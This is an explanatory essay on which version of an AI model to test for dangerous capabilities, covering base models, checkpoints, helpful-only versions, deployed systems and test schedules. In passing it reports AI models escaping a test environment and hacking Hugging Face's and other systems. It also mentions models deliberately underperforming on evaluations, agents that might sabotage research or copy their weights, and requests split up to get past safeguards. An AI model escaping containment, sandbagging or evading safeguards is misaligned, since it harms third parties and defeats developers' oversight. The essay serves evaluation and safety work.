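# Which version of an AI model to test for dangerous capabilities

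## The stages of training and the versions that can be tested

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, and government institutes and independent groups run some too. The results inform decisions about whether to continue training a model, whether to let staff use it, and whether and how to release it.

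Building a large model takes months, and the developer saves many copies along the way. These copies differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do. The tested version is the exact model, with its settings, tools and safeguards, on which evaluators ran a given test. It is often different from the version released to the public, which sometimes does not exist yet at the time of the test.

### From pretraining to release

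Suppose a company builds a language model called M. M is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts.

Pretraining comes first. The company feeds M an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights so that M gradually gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. The result is the base model, which has learned a great deal but does not behave like an assistant. Given a chemistry question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because questions in exam papers are often followed by more questions. Usually only the company's own researchers can use the base model, unless the company publishes it.

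The company saves M's weights to disk at intervals throughout training. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, though Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls it a "snapshot". Checkpoints of M therefore exist from before it could follow an instruction and from the week before release, but people outside the company rarely see any of them.

All training after pretraining is post-training. It commonly starts with instruction tuning, in which M trains on requests paired with good replies and begins to act as an assistant. Then, in reinforcement learning, M attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as running a program that M wrote. Many models also learn at this stage to reason at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since the start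 of 2025, a growing share of the gains in ability has come from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. After reinforcement learning, M can therefore be much more capable than the base model, as well as better behaved.

Safety training teaches M to decline harmful requests. The release candidate is the version the company then intends to ship. The company may also keep a helpful-only version, which has learned to follow instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones. Some documents call this the pre-mitigation model, and others call it a low-refusal model. Only the company's testers and a few outside experts who work with them have access to it.

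Real pipelines branch more than M's does. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose developers took the unusual step of publishing every stage and checkpoint. Qwen 3 32B, a comparable open model, has no public base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does to language models, lists three separate lines of training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that goes straight to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. The order of the stages also varies. Reinforcement learning comes before a round of training on preferences between answers in Apertus 1.5, another open model, but after it in OLMo 2. A test result for "Olmo 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which model in the family was tested.

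At release, the company leaves M's weights unchanged but adds filters that block certain inputs and outputs, monitoring, tools such as web search, rules about who may hold an account, and a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation). M and these additions together are the deployed system. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

Two products can share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report it published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes such a pair. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has some of those safeguards relaxed and is available only to vetted people and organisations. The November successors keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos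 5.2* (2026). A statement about what "the model" does in biology can therefore be true of only one of the two products.

M keeps changing after release. The company updates it, often with more fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Some customers may also fine-tune it for their own purposes. If the company publishes the weights, M becomes an open-weight model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, alter it and share the altered copy.

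### What the test measures

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, treats a skill as a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this standard, being good at biology does not in itself make a model dangerous. Evaluators therefore need to have in mind a particular harm, a particular kind of person who might cause it, and some idea of what currently hinders that person.

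*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three common assessment designs. The one that takes the fewest resources compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a specific skill, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, that experts believe holds attackers back when they lack it. The most realistic design simulates a large part of the attack, for example by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task, some with the model and some without, and comparing their results.

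A study's design can change its result. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing the multi-stage work itself. Both results can be right because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different tasks.

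No developer can run the full set of tests on every checkpoint, so someone has to choose which tests to run on which checkpoints. Benchmarks take days. Bottleneck assessments of a model near a worrying level of capability can take a couple of weeks after testers receive it, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that simulations with human participants are feasible for every model.

Every design also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, more computation or fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats it as a guard against underestimating what people could use a model to achieve. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) points out that researchers have repeatedly found previously unnoticed abilities in models, sometimes long after release. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks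 the skill, that the testers failed to find it, or that the model refused the questions or deliberately did badly on them.

### From a score to a threshold

Companies compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The thresholds are descriptions in words. For instance, one way for a model to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

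No benchmark produces "Critical" as a score, so developers set numerical marks on stand-in tasks and then use judgement. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy such weapons, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The Anthropic card gives these results for Mythos 5.1:

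| Test | Mark set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, on planning how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade the screening by DNA suppliers | All 5 criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All 5 criteria met for 1 pathogen |

The model passed the threshold on the first two tests but fell far short on the third, which Anthropic no longer trusts much and plans to drop. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution.

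For the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and the replacement of world-leading specialists, the verdict follows less strictly from the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, but complained that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have changed the decision. That complaint seems fair, and when a verdict rests so much on judgement, an error about which version produced a score can also go unnoticed. Some developers set their alarm levels below the real threshold to leave a safety buffer, but this helps only if the tested version was reasonably close to the one in question.

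### Three answers to one question about a pathogen

A test can measure what a model can do, what it will do when asked, or what an outsider can get from the deployed system. The results may differ for the same model.

Suppose testers ask M for a complete method of producing a dangerous virus. They first ask the helpful-only version, with web search and plenty of time to reason. It writes a protocol, and a virologist judges most of the steps to be sound. They then give the same request to the release candidate, without filters, and M declines. Finally, someone with an ordinary account tries the deployed system, where a filter blocks the request before M replies. Over several days, the same person asks small, innocent-looking questions about vaccine research and obtains part of the protocol.

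M can produce the protocol but refuses when asked. An outsider with patience could get some of it out of M. Rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps still works at times on real systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. M's refusal is therefore not evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and we can't conclude that any customer could obtain the protocol just because the helpful-only version produced it.

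What outsiders could get from a model also depends on who they are. A vetted biologist with relaxed safeguards would get more than an ordinary account holder, and a thief who had copied the weights would face no filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation therefore recommends that testers specify the attacker they have in mind. It also separates "maximal capability" evaluations from "safeguard" evaluations, and places the former after instruction tuning and before developers add safeguards, when a model is typically most powerful.

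The three answers appear in real reports. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 for its use in online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version was far from able to run an operation by itself, and the fully trained version refused. The model handled harmful requests in general better on Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without one. In this case, most of the reassurance about ability comes from the helpful-only result, because the refusals alone would not have shown readers whether the model was unable to help or just unwilling.

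### Testing at several stages, and the decisions that follow

The plan of testing a model repeatedly as it develops goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper proposed that developers study weaker models before a large training run to try to forecast its results, then test at regular intervals during the run and again before deployment. Testing would continue after deployment, because users discover new uses and developers make updates. The paper added that tests could be needed even before internal deployment, when only the developer's own staff or systems use the model. For example, a model that helps write a company's code might slip subtle weaknesses into it.

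They didn't want to wait until the end because late results would probably reveal little about the base model, especially after safety training. They also wanted the model tested both with and without its surrounding tools and filters. The paper is a blueprint and contains no experiments on how much versions differ. It also doesn't address what developers should do when they can thoroughly test only one or two versions, as is usually the case.

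Evaluators test one version of a model to inform a decision about another. For Mythos 5.1, several of the biology scores used to judge the final model came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, because refusals had lowered the results. The two versions differ more for some decisions than for others.

- Whether to continue training is a decision about a model that does not exist yet. The developer can test only the latest checkpoint or a weaker predecessor.
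- Whether to use the model internally concerns a version that may have fewer safeguards and better tools than any customer will get. Harm can occur at this point. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as CSIS recounts. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had put stricter isolation around internal work on such models and encrypted their checkpoints.
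- Whether to release the model as a service is a decision about the deployed system. The company keeps the weights and can tighten a filter or close an account when something goes wrong.
- Whether to release the weights is a decision about every version that anyone might later make from them. The developer cannot recall the files, and whoever downloads them can remove the refusals and leave out the filters.

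## Testing the pretrained base model

A base-model test evaluates a pretrained model for dangerous capabilities before any instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or safety training. Developers can get the result before spending anything on post-training, and refusals rarely interfere because the model has not yet been trained to refuse. However, a base model is difficult to test because it does not follow instructions, including instructions to answer a question.

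### Getting answers from a model that only continues text

The usual remedy is few-shot prompting. The tester writes several questions, each followed by a correct answer, and puts the real question at the end, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. A prompt written as a dialogue can do the same. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering, with the test question as the user's line.

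Base models differ in how much of this help they need. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the Qwen2.5 base models reason well with no template, possibly because of their pretraining data. A prompt that suits one family of models may therefore lead testers to underestimate another family's capabilities.

Multiple-choice scoring avoids the problem of free-form answers. The tester shows M a question with four options and reads the probability M gives each letter as the next piece of text. The most probable letter counts as M's answer, and random guessing scores 25%. WMDP, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a commonly used benchmark, has questions of this kind about knowledge that could be useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. But picking the right option is easier than producing the answer unaided.

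Testers can also skip questions altogether and measure how well M predicts text it has not seen before. They split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and record the probability P that M gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_T)

Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, and a lower value means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. The measure is precise, but it is not specific to any particular danger.

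A low score from a base model is hard to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may not be informative for an early-stage model that hasn't been fine-tuned, since the model may contain the relevant knowledge but fail to answer in the required format.

### Does a low base score limit every later version?

The case for relying on a base-model test runs as follows:

1. Pretraining supplies most of what a model knows.
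2. Every later version descends from the base model.
3. Therefore a low score for the base model sets a ceiling for all of them.

The first premise holds up well for knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the later techniques as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Some behaviours that seem to come from later training are also already present in the base model. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during reinforcement learning, when its model began to stop and rethink its work, but Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour in the base model. The premise also explains why some developers try to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

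The second premise is true of the weights, but new material can enter after pretraining, for example through distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with its base model. The distilled model solved clearly more problems, however many attempts both had. A test of the base model could not have revealed the extra ability, because it came from a different model.

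That leaves the conclusion, which depends on how much post-training can add without a stronger teacher.

### What reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without instruction tuning it first, and called the result R1-Zero. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked them. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers were equally wrong, none scored above the average, and the model learned nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally.

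On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school mathematics competition, the model's average score on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when its most frequent answer over many tries was counted. If a safety team had set an alarm at 50% on a test like this, the base model would have scored far below it, and the same model would have scored far above it 10,400 training steps later. A base model's low score on single tries therefore doesn't show that its score will stay low after further training.

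A weaker version of the argument might still hold, in which the ceiling is what the base model can do given many tries. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per maths problem. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage. The table shows the percentage of problems one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved as training progressed, on two sets of maths problems it had not trained on. Omni-MATH is the harder set.

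| Version | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled the single-try score on Omni-MATH, but with 256 tries the base model still scored higher, and its lead grew as training went on. On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another team had trained from it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base models' results do not seem to be due to lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind a base model's rare successes on the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it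 had solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more reliably but adds no new ones, so the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can solve. Some of their results don't quite fit this conclusion. On MATH500, all six training algorithms finished slightly above the base model at 256 tries, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model never did. The coding and image experiments also started from models with some post-training, so only the maths results strictly concern base models. I would put more weight on the broader pattern, which is that training greatly changed single-try scores but barely changed many-try scores.

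Other researchers read the evidence differently. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the project that produced many of the trained models in the study, had already described its training as "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement". A reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, meaning a planned order of tasks. Yue and colleagues had not ruled this out. They did not test whether much longer training would overtake the base model, and their models answered in one go and could not act, see what happened and try again. They named that kind of interaction, which AI agents use, as a likely way past the limit.

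### A small chance taken many times

Whether many-try scores matter for safety depends on what an attacker can do with many tries. Suppose the base version of M has a 2% chance of completing some task on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If training raised the single-try rate from 2% to 87%, an ordinary benchmark would show a huge gain, but one try by the trained model would only be as likely to succeed as 100 tries by the base model.

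The 87% is useful only to someone who can tell which try succeeded. In the experiments above, a program with the answer key checked each try. Someone trying to break into a computer can also automate the checking, with a script that runs all 100 versions of the attack code against a copy of the target. But a novice with 100 protocols for growing a virus, of which perhaps two are right, is back to a 2% chance if they pick one at random, and trying them all would take a great deal of laboratory work. In biology, then, training that only makes a model more reliable could still make it much more dangerous, even if Yue and colleagues are right that it adds no new solutions.

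The calculation also assumes that the 2% applies to each task. If it is an average over 100 tasks, M might always solve two of them and never solve the other 98, in which case repeated attempts would not solve any more tasks.

A base model's failures are also weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than they seem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per try has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, in which case testers will probably record that it cannot do the task. Reinforcement learning samples far more answers than testers do. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers in each of its 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in all, and could reinforce any rare success among them. So even if the base model limits what later training can achieve, a test of practical size may greatly underestimate that limit.

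### Text prediction as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much larger role for base-model scores. Pachocki argued in a post that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The post included scores for 13 OpenAI models on held-out text from the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

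Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be. This is a serious gap for dangerous-capability testing because no point on the scale corresponds to a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could therefore use a perplexity score to decide when to test harder, but not as a replacement for the tests.

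Comparing companies' models is also awkward. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes their per-token perplexity look better. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for.

The score also leaves out everything after pretraining, which is a harder problem. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed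 Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Ivanov estimated the effect for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose bases predict text equally well, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models.

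Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that testers cannot simply add a standard allowance for post-training to a base model's score. Progress on several measures sped up at about the time that companies began to use more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but it did not speed up on a test that allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch's tentative explanation is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. If so, the right allowance differs from task to task, and the developer would have to test a later version to find it.

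### Recalled knowledge and long tasks

A base-model test is most useful for risks that depend on recalled knowledge. If M does well on ordinary biology questions but scores no better than chance on questions about dangerous pathogens in the same format, it probably never learned the material, because the ordinary questions show that it can handle the format. Reinforcement learning on maths and code is unlikely to supply that knowledge, although a search tool or later training on biology texts could. A high score is also informative, because later versions will probably keep the knowledge even if they refuse to share it.

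Base scores also help predict how well later versions perform without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated. This matters for oversight because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning.

A base-model test misses the most on long tasks that use tools. Breaking into a company's network can take dozens of steps, and at each one the model has to run a command, read the output and recover from its mistakes. Raising M's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from about 12% to about 82%. Models are trained on this kind of work during post-training, so a developer that wants to know about cyberattacks or autonomous research has to test a post-trained version.

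## Testing checkpoints during training

A mid-training test is a dangerous-capability evaluation of a checkpoint that the developer still plans to train further. The checkpoint can come from pretraining or from a later stage such as reinforcement learning. A test of a nearly finished model mainly informs the decision about release, while mid-training results inform earlier decisions, such as whether to continue the run, how tightly to guard the weights and which staff may use the model. The two kinds of test become hard to distinguish towards the end of a run, because a checkpoint from the last week may be almost identical to the release candidate.

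*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it. The case for testing during training appears in a single footnote. Companies already save checkpoints to see how a run is going, so it "may be sensible" to require them to test some of these. Otherwise a dangerous capability that appears halfway through could spread outside the company, or further training could strengthen it. The footnote doesn't specify how often to test or what result should stop a run.

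### Harm before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that a company can put the public at risk just by having a powerful model or using it in-house. A carmaker, by contrast, can crash-test a new car shortly before sale, because the car endangers hardly anyone until customers drive it.

Theft is the clearest example. Suppose M learns to plan serious cyberattacks in week 6 of a 20-week run, and the developer first tests for this in week 20. For 14 weeks, the weights were protected only by security the company thought adequate for a weaker model. A thief who copied them in week 10 would have a model that can plan serious cyberattacks. Stopping the run doesn't help much, because the files still exist. METR points out that training is less reversible in this respect than internal use or public release,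 both of which a company can end. To remove the risk completely, the developer would have to delete the checkpoints, an option that Anderljung and colleagues raise for models whose severe risks nobody can reduce.

Internal deployment brings other risks. An employee could misuse a model that has few safeguards. The model, working as an agent on the company's systems, could also pursue goals nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights elsewhere. METR therefore wants companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It has since begun to study the problem from inside a company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks at Anthropic working out how a malicious Claude might secretly run itself on the company's computers.

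Accidents can also happen during training or testing. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, happened during internal testing, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) traces the problem to training two months earlier. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was still developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company made a setup error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office in the US Congress. Testing a model for hacking ability is risky if the model turns out to be good at hacking. Testers therefore need to isolate a checkpoint strictly enough for the worst result they think plausible, since the last measured result may be out of date.

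Release tests are still necessary, as METR says. They can prevent a great deal of misuse by customers, but they come too late to prevent harms that can occur before the model has any customers.

### How a test schedule works

A developer can test at set times, after set amounts of training compute, or when scores jump on indicator tests that take few resources to run.

The simplest approach is to test at fixed time intervals. Suppose a developer gives testers a checkpoint of a model every 14 days, and the full set of tests takes 10 days. On day 0, the testers start work on a checkpoint that cannot write working attack code, so their report on day 10 is reassuring. But the model gained that ability a few hours after the checkpoint was saved. The testers receive the next checkpoint on day 14 and finish testing it on day 24. By then, the model has had the ability for almost 24 days without anyone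 knowing, and it has probably kept improving, unless the developer paused training to wait for the results.

The longest delay is the interval between tests plus the time a test takes. If the ability is equally likely to appear on any day, the average delay is half the interval plus the time a test takes. The table compares three schedules for a 12-week run.

| Schedule | Longest delay | Average delay | Rounds of tests |
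|---|---|---|---|
| Every 14 days, 10 days per round | 24 days | 17 days | 6 |
| Every 7 days, 10 days per round | 17 days | 13.5 days | 12 |
| Every 14 days, 3 days per round | 17 days | 10 days | 6 |

Testing every week instead of every two weeks cuts the longest delay to 17 days. Shortening each round from 10 days to 3 does the same, and it gives a shorter average delay with half as many rounds. Weekly 10-day rounds would also overlap, so the developer would need a second team. However, some of the most informative tests are slow, and a 3-day round would probably have to leave them out.

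Computation-based schedules use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A doubling rule works for comparing one generation of models with the next, but within a single run the gaps between tests keep growing. If a company uses the same number of chips throughout a 64-day run and tests on day 8, the next tests fall on days 16, 32 and 64, with none between the halfway point and the end. The rule can also miss reinforcement learning altogether. If that stage adds only 10% to the computation already used, it will not trigger a test, even though R1-Zero's maths scores show how much a model can change during it.

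With an indicator schedule, the developer runs a short test on every checkpoint and starts the full tests when the score jumps. M's team might give each night's checkpoint 200 short programming tasks and order full tests if the success rate is 10 percentage points higher than at the last full test. Part of any difference between two scores is due to chance. When the success rate is near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points. If M had not improved at all, a 10-point trigger would start the full tests in about one comparison in 40, and a 5-point trigger in about one in six.

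Developers already collect signals of this kind for other purposes. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ranks checkpoints by the rewards the model earned on difficult examples during training, so the developer does not have to run the model again. But the method is meant to find the best checkpoint to keep, and a model's rewards on maths problems may be a poor guide to its abilities in biology. Of the 14 reinforcement learning toolkits the survey compares, 13 include some way to check gains in capability, but none includes a way to audit risks such as unsafe behaviour. A developer using one of these toolkits would have to add its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

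Unlike these schedules, METR's minimum rule ties the test to an event, which is when staff start using M widely. They cannot do so until the results are in. If testing takes 10 days, they wait 10 days for each new version, but they never use an untested one widely.

### Delay when the tests are imperfect

The calendar example assumed that a test always detects an ability the model has. If the testers miss the ability in the day-14 checkpoint, they can next detect it in the day-28 checkpoint, and they report on day 38.

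Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of detection with imperfect tests. It rests on these assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, y, and each test looks for a particular level on that scale.
- The AI's true level at time t is y_t. Every test for a higher level comes back negative, so there are no false alarms.
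- Tests have a sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which they detect a capability at level y when the AI has it.
- The evaluators' estimate of the danger is the highest level at which any test came back positive.

The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. Let y* be the capability threshold. Once the AI has passed it, the chance that the evaluators have still not noticed is:

P(not noticed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

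If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(y_t − y*)). As the AI moves further past the threshold, more tests can come back positive, and the chance that none does shrinks exponentially. One unit past the threshold, that chance is 14% if k = 2 and 61% if k = 0.5. The estimate of danger also trails the true level by about 1/k units on average, which is half a unit at k = 2 and two units at k = 0.5.

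Bova and colleagues then worked through examples on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. In one pair of examples, the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale. In the other pair, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests.

| Tests | Average delay, if noticed | Chance of never noticing |
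|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 steps | Close to zero |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

A testing programme's average delay can be misleading because it covers only the crossings that the evaluators eventually notice. In the last row, where the harder tests are removed, the weak programme's average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps, even though the evaluators now miss 40% of crossings.

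Concentrating on the hardest tests can lengthen the delay. When Bova and colleagues put nearly all the sensitivity above level 6, the delay grew by about one step, because few tests covered the levels just past the threshold. The evaluators also saw little of the AI's rise towards the threshold and had less time to prepare. The paper recommends dividing a limited budget between tests near the AI's current level and tests well above it.

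Repeating a test may also be less useful than it seems. In their model, Bova and colleagues assume that a test that has missed a capability will miss it again, so only tests for newly reached levels add information. If so, the testers who missed M's hacking ability on day 14 would miss it on day 28 too, unless they had changed the test or M had advanced far enough to pass a harder one. Real test results probably persist only in part, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next but flaws in a task's design remain.

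These numbers are illustrative and can't be converted into days, because a step is a unit of AI progress. The model also leaves out the time it takes to run a test. Real evaluations do produce false alarms, and an AI model might deliberately do badly on them. Dangers also combine, so moderate abilities to plan and to deceive could be worse together than either would suggest when measured on a single scale. Bova and colleagues looked at two real sets of evaluations, from METR and Apollo Research, but left a full case study to later work because the sensitivity of real tests is hard to infer. Their results are a good reason to worry about gaps in a set of tests, but they don't show how often a developer should test.

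### Astra, August and September 2026

While OpenAI was still developing Astra, it ran a few days of internal tests and expert assessments and could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing down one of its own models over cyber risks.

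On August 18, the company disclosed a wider pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a good deal of other work with Astra. That run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI formally designated the model as Critical in *Path to Astra*.

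The designation came 25 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI used the time to gather better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but the company suspected that some of the material was in the training data. It therefore built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than the previous model. Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before tightening security, Astra would have spent those 25 days under the old rules. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a better trigger for precautions during training than "has reached", although it will sometimes delay a model that turns out to be less dangerous.

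Press reports blurred this distinction. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. It also reported that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development at that point. OpenAI still said only that Astra "may" have the capability.

It is also unclear how much of the pause was due to the Astra tests. The tests led directly to the August 7 restrictions. But in September OpenAI said the two-week training pause came after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and was meant to strengthen the security of its training systems. None of the three statements identifies the checkpoint that OpenAI tested or the date when Astra first had the capability. Outsiders therefore can't work out how long the capability went unnoticed, which a test schedule is supposed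 to limit.

OpenAI has since moved towards checks before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as an aspiration for now. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

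### Objections and replies

The most common practical complaint is that a partly trained model is hard to test. A pretraining checkpoint, like a finished base model, has trouble following instructions. Testers can partly get around this by briefly fine-tuning a copy, which leaves the main run untouched. OpenAI's first framework already included fine-tuning for the dangerous capability before the test. The test result is still only a lower bound on the model's capability, because months of proper post-training may bring out more than a few days of fine-tuning. The problem is much smaller late in reinforcement learning, when the model already follows instructions and uses tools.

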